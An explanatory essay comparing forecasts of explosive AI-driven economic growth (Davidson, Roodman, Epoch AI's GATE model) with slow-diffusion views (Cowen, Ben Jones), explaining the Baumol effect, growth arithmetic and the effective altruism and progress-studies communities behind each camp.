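# Explosive growth or slow diffusion: the dispute over AI's economic impact and what it explains about alarm over AI

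## The two forecasts and the people who make them

Economists and AI researchers disagree unusually widely about how AI will affect economic growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. One group of forecasters expects AI to spread slowly through firms and governments, as electricity and computers did, and to add a fraction of a percentage point to that rate. Another group takes seriously the possibility that AI will replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research, and drive growth of 30% a year. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, called that outcome explosive growth and gave it a probability of at least 10% this century. The slow forecast is common in the progress studies movement and the fast one among effective altruists, who also became far more alarmed about AI after 2022.

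The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected forecasts for 2025 to 2035 in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Most economists in the collection expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Most AI insiders, meaning people who work in or close to the AI companies, expect 3 to 30%. Of the fourteen economic studies in Cunningham's table, nine fall within the economists' range, including estimates from Goldman Sachs (1.5 points), the International Monetary Fund (0.2 points, for Europe) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model (0.15 points). Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, estimates 0.07 points, just below that range. Two studies are far above it. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year in a scenario where machines take over all work within twenty years, and a model from the research group Epoch AI produces 30%. Epoch's lead author,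 Ege Erdil, does not himself expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) give some prominent examples of insiders' forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. But insiders who publish forecasts may not be typical of their colleagues. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median employee of an AI company expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, as did the median academic economist.

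### Levels, growth rates and what they measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. It also equals the world's population multiplied by average income, since whatever one person spends on goods and services becomes somebody's income. Growth figures leave out inflation, so an economy that grows by 3% has produced 3% more goods and services, or better ones.

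Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A factory's TFP doubles if it makes twice as much with the same workers and machines, but stays the same if it has to double both to do so. Economists therefore usually measure technical progress by TFP growth.

Cunningham's table mixes these measures. Acemoglu's number is for TFP, Goldman Sachs's is for output per worker, and Korinek and Suh's 18% is the whole growth rate, not just the part AI adds. This makes the forecasts within the lower band harder to compare, but it cannot explain the gap between the bands. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two of the economists in the table, multiply a TFP gain by only about 1.5 to convert it into a gain in output per worker.

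A further distinction, between the level of GDP and its growth rate, causes more trouble. The level is the size of the economy at some date, and the growth rate is how fast that size changes. A technology can raise the level once and leave later growth no faster than before, which is roughly what electrification and computers did on the usual reading of economic history. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published in AI Frontiers, confuses the two when it compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek's 18% and reports a 25-fold difference. Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, while Korinek's is a rate for each year. With both expressed per year, the ratio is about 250.

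Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that this implies. At an annual growth rate of *g*, the economy after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its present size.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
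| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The American economy now grows at roughly 2% a year. Someone who expects a remarkable doubling of the economy by 2041 is in effect forecasting 4.7%. Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which is more than most of the economists in Cunningham's collection expect. The 30% rate at the bottom of the table is 15 times as high as 2%, but after 15 years it would produce an economy 38 times as large as 2% would. After 25 years the economy would be about 700 times its present size.

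Small increases in growth also add up over time. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and the best-known proponent of slow diffusion, expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the economy after 15 years is about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. For the United States, whose GDP was about $31 trillion at the start of 2026, that would mean about $3 trillion more output a year by then. A forecaster can therefore expect slow diffusion and still think AI is an important technology.

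How quickly growth speeds up matters as well. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, worked out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the results in dollars. Without AI, GDP reaches $33.6 trillion in January 2030. It reaches $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario climbs to 15% a year, but it averages only about 9% over the four years because the fast years come last. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so an economist with the first two years of data would have trouble telling which one was under way.

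### The Baumol effect

Much of the argument between the two camps depends on an observation by the economist William Baumol. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a rising share of spending, which holds back the growth of the whole economy.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers produce only clothes and nursing care, and each can make one unit of either in a day. Households want the two in equal amounts, so 50 people sew, 50 people nurse, and the country gets 50 baskets a day, each with one unit of clothing and one of care. Then new machines make every clothing worker ten times as productive. About nine workers can now clothe everybody, the other 91 work in nursing, and the country gets about 91 baskets a day. Productivity in half the economy has risen by 900%, but total output has risen by only about 82%. Care's share of spending has grown from half to about 91%, because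 clothes have become so much cheaper.

A second tenfold improvement in clothing raises output to 99 baskets, a gain of only 9%. If clothes required no labour, 100 workers would provide 100 units of care, and output would stop at 100 baskets. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as nurses became more productive.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that households want clothes and care in fixed proportions. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. In the example it is zero. Any value between zero and one still leaves a ceiling, but a higher one. At 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use for the tasks in their model, the economy would level off at four times its original size instead of twice. Above one there is no ceiling. With an elasticity of two, households buy so many of the cheaper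 clothes that clothing's share of spending rises. The first tenfold improvement multiplies output by 5.5, and the second multiplies it by a further nine.

Farming is the standard historical case. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones who worked on the Anthropic scenarios), mentions an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours in 2018 with a single combine. Agriculture has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. Computing followed the same course. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Jones concludes that how an economy fares depends on the things people want and are still bad at making.

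In reply to Jones, Davidson accepted the Baumol effect but argued that output could rise a great deal before it took hold, because first-rate mental work is scarce today and AI could make it plentiful. The clothing economy also illustrates this point. It grew 82% before it stalled, and if the machines had arrived over three years, growth would have averaged 22% a year, within the 20–30% range that Open Philanthropy's researchers associate with "transformative AI". If machines also learned to nurse, there would be no slow sector left. The example therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because the outcome depends on which tasks AI will leave undone, how much of spending they account for, and for how long.

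### Two communities, and many people outside both

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has given more than $4 billion with the couple, to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to the welfare of farmed animals. It chooses causes by their importance, how much money they already attract and how much additional funding could achieve. Growth forecasts affect how important it judges AI to be. Davidson explained that the larger AI's effect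 on society and the sooner it comes, the stronger the case for spending on AI's risks.

Progress studies is younger and looser. Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and Cowen named it in a 2019 essay in *The Atlantic*, which called for a discipline to study why some places and periods advance much faster than others, and how to bring about more such progress. Its members are mostly economists, bloggers and policy advocates. They write about housing, energy, infrastructure and the organisation of science, and a recurring theme is how often permits, incumbents and habit keep a working technology out of use. People with that background tend to ask what will delay a new invention. Cowen, Eli Dourado and Matt Clancy have asked this about AI.

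The camps overlap a good deal in people and funding, so you can't infer these people's growth forecasts from who employs or funds them. Clancy, who doubts that explosive growth is likely, worked for Open Philanthropy. While Davidson's report was in preparation, Open Philanthropy sought comments from outside economists and, as Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* recounts, recruited Jones as a reviewer. Jones replied that 30% growth was very unlikely. In 2025 Open Philanthropy also started a $120 million Abundance & Growth Fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. It says it was the earliest major backer of the movement to build more housing, a favourite cause in progress studies.

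Many of the economists with modest forecasts belong to neither community, including Acemoglu and the staff economists of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Aghion and Bunel use the same formula for TFP as Acemoglu. They read the evidence on its inputs differently, however, and their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his. Moll and Imas don't fit neatly into either band. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

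This leaves two questions. The first is who has the better case on growth, the forecasters who think AI could remove human labour as a limit on output or those who expect slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks to keep the gains small. The second is whether that dispute explains why effective altruists are more alarmed about AI than progress economists, or merely accompanies the difference. Alarm here means how probable and how urgent a person thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is. Open Philanthropy began to fund work on AI safety in 2015, six years before Davidson's report. That is evidence against the simplest explanation, that effective altruists worry more because they expect AI to transform the economy and progress economists worry less because they do not. A belief in very powerful AI could have produced both the forecast of explosive growth and the alarm.

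## The case for explosive growth

People who take explosive growth seriously start from the fact that the world economy usually grew faster as it became larger. They attribute this speed-up to a feedback between people and ideas, which they argue AI could restart. They also point out that ordinary economic models, built to describe the last hundred years, produce very fast growth once machines can do people's work. The historical argument is the most striking but also the easiest to attack.

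### Twelve thousand years of data

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman studied estimates of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or $400 each for four million people, and ends at about $74 trillion. There are no economic records from the Stone Age, but population gives a rough idea of output because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800.

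An economy that grows at a constant percentage rate doubles at regular intervals. The long series looks nothing like that. Ten thousand years ago GWP took something like 3,000 years to double, and now it takes 20 to 30. Roodman found that a power law fits the data much better. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of GWP = *a* × GWP^*b*

The growth rate stays constant if *b* is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if *b* is positive. On Roodman's fitted curve *b* is about 0.56, so the growth rate doubles whenever the economy becomes three and a half times as large, and each step takes half as long as the one before. Steps of 40, 20, 10 years and so on add up to less than 80 years, however many there are. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, 2047 for Roodman's data. It passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion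 at the start of 2046.

Curves like this have been wrong before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and, evidently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Wars, plagues and financial crises knock an economy off any smooth path, so Roodman added random shocks to the model to see whether they would soften the result. He ran it 10,000 times, and the actual GWP figures mostly fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones, a close fit. When the simulations started from 2019, growth exploded in practically every run. The median date was still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The version of the paper posted this year, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes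 in the growth rate*, has the same median date.

Roodman's model reaches infinite output in 2047, which he takes as a sign that the model stops working before then. For instance, inventions take time to spread, and with that delay the economy becomes very large instead of infinite. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom used them up and output crashed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that AI is the most plausible route to another explosion.

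The model also fits poorly in two periods. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 are similarly high. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model's gradual acceleration implies. Since 1990, growth has instead been slower than the model predicts. The fitted curve implies growth of almost 7% in 2020, while GWP grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. A curve with the same *b* that starts from the actual rate doesn't reach infinity until about 2070. The predicted date of infinite output therefore deserves little weight, though the general pattern of acceleration may still deserve some.

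### The ideas feedback loop

A curve can fit past growth without explaining it, so Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), looked for a mechanism behind both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. He found one in the work of growth economists such as Michael Kremer and Charles Jones.

The case for explosive growth depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a country builds a second copy of every factory and doubles its workforce, it makes twice as much. If it also finds a way to make every factory twice as productive, it makes four times as much, and it needs to discover the method only once. For most of history, better methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson illustrates this with a population that doubles after every 100 new ideas. A small population might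 need 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred. With more people, the next hundred might take 1,000 years, and the hundred after that 300.

The standard equation for the growth of ideas makes this precise. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a version that amounts to:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^φ

*A* is the level of technology (measured by TFP), *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. The exponent φ (phi) determines how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

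Technology grows at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, that happens when technology grows at (λ/φ) × *n*. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States. Research effort that grows by 4% a year therefore gives TFP growth of about 1.3%, and each doubling of technology takes nearly nine times as much research effort as the last. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would gradually slow.

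Now suppose that machines do the research, and that society builds them out of its output. It always spends the same share of output on new machines, and a fixed fraction of the machines do research. At first their number grows by 4% a year, like the human researchers. Once technology has doubled, each machine produces twice as much, so the same share of output pays for growth of 8% a year in the number of machines. After another doubling it pays for 16%. Here is what the equation gives in the two cases, with λ set to one:

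| Level of technology (today = 1) | Years to reach it if researchers grow 4% a year | Years to reach it if output pays for machine researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 46 |
| 4 | 108 | 72 |
| 8 | 162 | 85 |
| 16 | 217 | 91 |

Every doubling takes 54 years with human researchers, while successive doublings with machines take 46, 26, 13 and 6 years, even though ideas get harder to find at the same pace in both cases. With machines, the equation gives an infinite value after about 98 years. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and the example assumes that the machines never wear out or run short of materials or electricity.

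Erdil and Besiroglu derive a general condition for acceleration. Some inputs, such as machines, are "accumulable", meaning that an economy can get more of them by spending more of its output. The variable *d* is the percentage by which output rises, with technology unchanged, when all the accumulable inputs rise by 1%. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + *d* is greater than one. In a modern economy capital is accumulable and human labour isn't, so *d* is about 0.3, the sum is about 0.62, and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines can replace workers, every input except technology can double when output does, so *d* is one and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if a shortage of land, for example, lowered *d*, as long as *d* stayed above 0.68.

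This also lets Davidson explain why growth stopped speeding up. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, so labour was accumulable too. Then, in the demographic transition, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas kept raising incomes, but higher incomes no longer led people to have more children, which broke the feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year since 1900. World population kept rising, but because ideas are getting harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

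Davidson argues against another explanation for why growth levelled off, such as research becoming sharply harder. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with research as hard as it actually became.

AI could restore the loop if it could replace people in a very wide range of work, including research, starting companies and improving factories. Extra output would then pay for more AI workers. Their ideas would improve chips and software, so the same money would run more AI workers. Davidson's condition is demanding, because a few essential steps in finding and applying ideas could slow the rest if they still needed people.

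Without such AI, the same theory predicts slower growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow markedly this century, so the number of researchers should grow more slowly, and technology should advance more slowly as a result. Davidson therefore gave a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of around 40%, to growth slowing by 2100 to 1.4% a year, a rate at which the world economy takes about 50 years to double. He gave explosive growth a probability of at least 10%, with a central estimate of around 25%. He described both central estimates as unstable.

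The 10% is the product of two probabilities. Davidson put the probability that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100 at more than 30%, and the probability that explosive growth would follow if it did at more than a third. Much of his caution in 2021 was therefore about when human-level AI would arrive rather than its economic effects. His earlier estimate for human-level AI by 2100 was about 20%, while his colleague Ajeya Cotra's was 80%. Anyone who is now nearly certain that such AI will arrive in time would put the probability of explosive growth at a third or more by the same calculation. The disagreement is then about the second probability, which depends on what an economy does with human-level AI.

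### A gradual climb or a single jump

Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth instead describe growth that was slow for thousands of years, rose once around the industrial revolution, and then stayed at its new level. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, for example, proposed a model in which farming limits early growth because the amount of land is fixed. When technology becomes good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need much less land, and growth rises to a new rate. This change happens only once, so the model gives no particular reason to expect another rise.

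The old data can't settle whether growth accelerated gradually or in a jump. According to Davidson, they are so uncertain that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Roodman's own results are evidence for a jump, because his gradual model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century.

The best evidence for the loop comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. But the comparison covers only five cases, and it bears on whether larger populations invent more, not on how smoothly growth increased.

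Davidson concludes that the loop mattered a good deal and that something else also changed around the industrial revolution. He adds, correctly, that a single past jump wouldn't rule out another. But if the loop caused the long acceleration, that is a positive reason to expect AI to speed up growth. A single jump for reasons peculiar to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries would support a much weaker argument, because it would show only that growth rates can change.

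### Machines in place of workers

The remaining argument does not depend on ancient history. Davidson asks what would happen if someone built a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who needed them most. Output would rise. A second billion would help less, and after ten billion another billion would make almost no difference, because nobody would be left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it explains why a country can't keep growing quickly just by adding equipment. But if factories could also produce AI systems that use laptops as well as people do, every new laptop would come with an AI system to use it. Investment would then increase output, which would pay for more investment, and the process would not run out of workers.

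Erdil and Besiroglu, who had funding from Open Philanthropy, give three reasons why such AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. One is the acceleration condition described above. Another is that the number of digital workers could grow very quickly even if technology did not improve. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and a best guess of the human brain's computing power. At that price, growth would exceed 30% a year if the economy invested 20% of its output, a normal share for a Western country.

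The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If a human-level AI needed ten times as much computing power, which is still within the range of expert estimates for the brain, the economy would have to invest all of its output. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold difference would disappear in roughly eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. It assumes, too, that additional workers are all equally useful. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that more workers without better technology might only produce more of the same goods, and people may not want ten times as many.

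Their last reason is that automation could cause a burst of growth even if it left some tasks to people. In one of their examples, AI becomes practically unlimited in 90% of tasks, humans keep the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output then rises 100-fold before the human tasks prevent further growth. Growth would average more than 30% a year if that rise took less than about 17 years, but would stay far below that if it took 80. They consider this their weakest argument, because nobody knows how many tasks will stay with people, and the automation could take decades.

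Erdil and Besiroglu then go through nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains from breaking ranks would be enormous |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could grow about 100-fold before land or energy ran out |
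| AI takes over tasks too slowly | 10–33% | The transition would probably take 40 years at most, and the last tasks would add the most |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past GDP figures show no consistent bias |
| Research turns out harder than expected | 1–10% | Growth in the number of digital workers could be enough |
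| People prefer human services | 1–10% | Few services depend on a human provider |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from them |

Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do nearly all work. If the nine objections were independent, their individual estimates would imply a lower probability, between 9% and 57%, that none applied. Their overall range is higher because they expect the objections to hold or fail together. They reason that if large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems in general, they will find ways around shortages of land, gaps in research and slow factories. This is a reasonable guess, but much of the final probability depends on it, and they have no data to test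 it with.

The reply on regulation is also open to doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu point to England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. But those laws tried to keep a technology from foreigners while leaving English manufacturers free to use it. A law that stops a hospital from replacing its doctors with AI applies at home, where enforcement is easier. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that there are few historical cases of governments regulating something that could raise output tenfold.

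### A simulation of the whole economy

Epoch AI combined these mechanisms in a computer simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), which has three parts. First, investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Second, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Finally, people, digital workers and capital produce output, and part of that output is reinvested in chips and research. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, says its main effect is that it lets labour accumulate through digital workers.

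Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth of 30% a year requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks that still need people to hold growth back much more.

Several assumptions explain the result. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of consumers and, in the standard version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Companies use an AI system as soon as it can do a job, without the usual delays in adoption, although building up capital quickly costs extra. People who lose their tasks move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do. The model doesn't distinguish office work from work that needs a robot. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so unautomated tasks slow growth but don't stop it.

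The speed of automation matters more than the 30% figure suggests. With an elasticity of 0.6, AI that automated 30% of tasks and then stopped improving could raise output to about two and a half times its original level, which is only five years of growth at 20%. Growth stays high in the simulation because the planner invests vast sums in AI, which allows it to automate further tasks without a pause. The optimal AI investment for 2025 in the simulation is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest investments announced so far, is $500 billion.

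Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so wide. Real companies may be investing far too little, perhaps because they can't capture most of the benefits of their research. Investors may also have good reasons for caution that the model leaves out, such as regulation, taxes or the cost of robots. In that case the growth figures are too high as well, because they depend on the same investment.

The team added three things to the model that could slow growth: investors were uncertain how far automation could go, developers ignored most of the wider benefits of their research, and displaced workers never found new tasks. With all three included, the economy still grew 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, and growth became explosive near full automation. So the result doesn't depend on leaving out any one of these. But none of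 the additions made companies slow to adopt AI, and slow adoption is the objection that progress economists care about most.

Other omissions lower GATE's growth estimates. The model leaves out technical progress outside AI, and it can't represent a burst of progress in which AI improves its own software without more chips. Epoch AI stresses that the outputs depend on the assumptions and are not its forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. In the standard run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

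### Jones's objections and Davidson's replies

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones agreed with much of Davidson's report, including the point that growth accelerated greatly in the past. He noted that incomes can't have grown at modern rates for long before the nineteenth century, because people further back would then have been too poor to survive. But he rejected the step from past acceleration to 30% growth.

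Davidson argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might rise tenfold again. Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure. If growth began at 0.03%, it has risen 100-fold, and by the same reasoning it could now reach 300%. If it began at zero, the ratio is infinite. The rise in percentage points is about three in every case, while another tenfold increase, from 3% to 30%, would be a rise of 27 points, which nobody has ever seen.

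Davidson accepted that the ratio was shaky and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, when growth was about 0.3%, discussing whether it could reach 3%. The second economist would have been wrong to dismiss the idea because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points and because an economy doubling every 25 years seemed absurd. Davidson also suggested using only growth rates that societies had sustained through several doublings of the economy, which would exclude ratios that start from almost nothing.

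The story of 1600 is a good answer to the objection that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to think such growth is likely. To argue that it is likely, Davidson needs the loop or the models in which machines replace workers.

Jones then asked people to picture what such growth would mean. If incomes double every two and a half years, they become about 1,000 times as high after 25 years (about 700 times at exactly 30% annual growth). The average American income today is about 100 times the minimum a person needs to survive. Twenty-five years of explosive growth would therefore have to multiply living standards by ten times as much as everything from farming to heart surgery has so far.

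Davidson answered that this comparison exaggerates, because early progress mostly supported more people rather than making them richer. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring roughly as much progress as the past century. Jones granted the point but replied that the length of the boom mattered more, since a hundred years at 30% would make people 250 billion times as rich. He found a burst of about a decade more plausible, though even a decade at 30% would leave the economy 14 times as large. Davidson agreed that the claim becomes less believable the longer the growth has to last.

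Davidson also proposed a way for economies to grow very fast without inventing much. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average income in the world is around $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise 100-fold, which over 18 years means growth of about 30% a year. Jones thought this was a different argument. Poor countries have had access to modern technology for decades, and economists usually blame corruption, insecure property rights and conflict for their failure to use it. He saw no explanation of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson replied that skills matter too, since highly trained migrants to poor countries often earn nearly as much there as they would in rich ones. AI could supply such skills cheaply, he argued.

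Physical equipment raises a more practical problem. To double productivity every two and a half years, Jones argued, countries would almost certainly have to replace much of what they had just built. The move from horses to aeroplanes left stables empty and required airports, supply chains and pilots. The next improvement would make the airports obsolete. Adding more of the same machines often doesn't help. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Somebody has to invent a faster way to travel, and inventions need experiments. If testing an AI system's theory requires a larger particle collider, researchers have to wait until it is built.

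Davidson's main answer was that much valuable work needs little new equipment. AI systems as good as the best human experts could provide medical advice, legal work, teaching and business consulting to everyone who wanted them. They could also guide plumbers and factory workers through their jobs in real time. Jones replied that such services would soon make up little of GDP because of the Baumol effect. By his calculation, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson used a different value for how easily tasks substitute for one another and got a fourfold increase, enough for about five years of growth at 30%.

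Davidson put the chance that any bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but said he had spent very little time on the question. Jones wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general thinking. Progress since then has weakened that part of his case, but his points about equipment and experiments do not depend on it.

Finally, Jones expected the people who would lose out to fight back. These include doctors and lawyers, as well as pilots and aeroplane owners who don't want their skills or fleets to become worthless. He also doubted that governments would dismiss most of their own unionised staff. Politicians already struggle with the job losses that occur at ordinary rates of growth.

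Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays but did not think it could stop explosive growth for good. If a single region let AI and robots run its economy, its output would soar, and other regions would either copy it or shrink in comparison. But a country that produced 1% of GWP and grew by 30% a year would need about 20 years to match the combined output of the rest of the world, if the rest grew by 3% a year. It would also need chips, raw materials and customers from countries that had chosen differently, and a government able to overrule its own doctors, pilots and civil servants.

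## The case for slow diffusion

Economists who expect slow diffusion mostly accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that hospitals, regulators, building sites, managers and voters will change nearly as quickly, and output depends on all of them. Tyler Cowen has made a numerical estimate of the result and has defended it since 2023, through several generations of AI models.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

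Cowen first estimated AI's effect in a Bloomberg column of August 2023, guessing that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual American growth. *The economic impact of AI*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, excerpts the column. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, settled on half a point and again called it a guess. He repeated that estimate in a keynote in New York in May 2026. According to a description of the talk reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), "human bottlenecks" limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

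Cowen says he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it, and he wrote in 2023 that nothing else on the horizon was likely to raise growth more. By his figures, an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make average American income in 50 years almost $275,000 instead of about $215,000. In an interview with the AI company Sana, he said the extra half point would be enough to fix America's budget deficit.

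When the interviewer asked what would persuade him to expect a boost of two points or more, Cowen said he would raise his estimate immediately if the country's most inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, which he considered highly unlikely. Better models alone would therefore not change his forecast. But he offers no calculation to support half a point rather than, say, two. His reasons explain why growth should not explode, and they are consistent with a wide range of lower figures.

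One of those reasons is the industrial revolution, which transformed Britain at growth rates that look unremarkable today. Annual growth was about 0.6% between 1760 and 1780, and averaged about 2.4% in the strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. A profitable steelworks might need a railway nearby, and the railway companies first had to agree on the width of the track. Cowen thinks nobody could have rushed all these steps, and that AI will face a similar sequence.

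### The slow half of the economy

Much of the economy is also slow to adopt anything new. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen guessed that government consumption makes up 18% of the American economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that nonprofits bring the total to about half. These organisations rarely disappear when they fall behind, and he thinks replacing them would take perhaps 30 years. The Baumol effect adds to the problem, because these sectors take up a larger share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

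The total is probably too high, because a state-run school counts as both government and education, and a nonprofit hospital as both health care and nonprofit. But even a somewhat smaller slow sector makes explosive growth very difficult. If half the economy keeps growing by 2% a year, the other half has to grow by 58% for the whole to grow by 30%. For the whole to grow by 2.5%, the fast half needs to grow by only 3%. The slow half is therefore a good reason to doubt 30% growth, but it does little to justify a forecast of just half a point of extra growth, which also requires AI to do rather little for shops, factories and banks.

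Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed with Cowen about which organisations would resist AI longest. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he said that voters want more change from government than they are getting, so it may move slightly faster than Cowen expects, while large, established companies might resist more. But those companies have competitors, and a bank that ignores AI will lose customers to one that uses it to cut fees. Countries compete too, as in Davidson's example of a region that lets AI run its economy. Competition is a strong argument against Cowen's view where customers can leave, but people can't easily leave a government office or the only hospital in town.

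A new sector might also grow without anyone reforming the old ones. Suppose companies run almost entirely by AI start at 1% of the economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows by 2%. After five and a half years the whole economy would be growing by 30%, and after about seven the new companies would produce half of all output.

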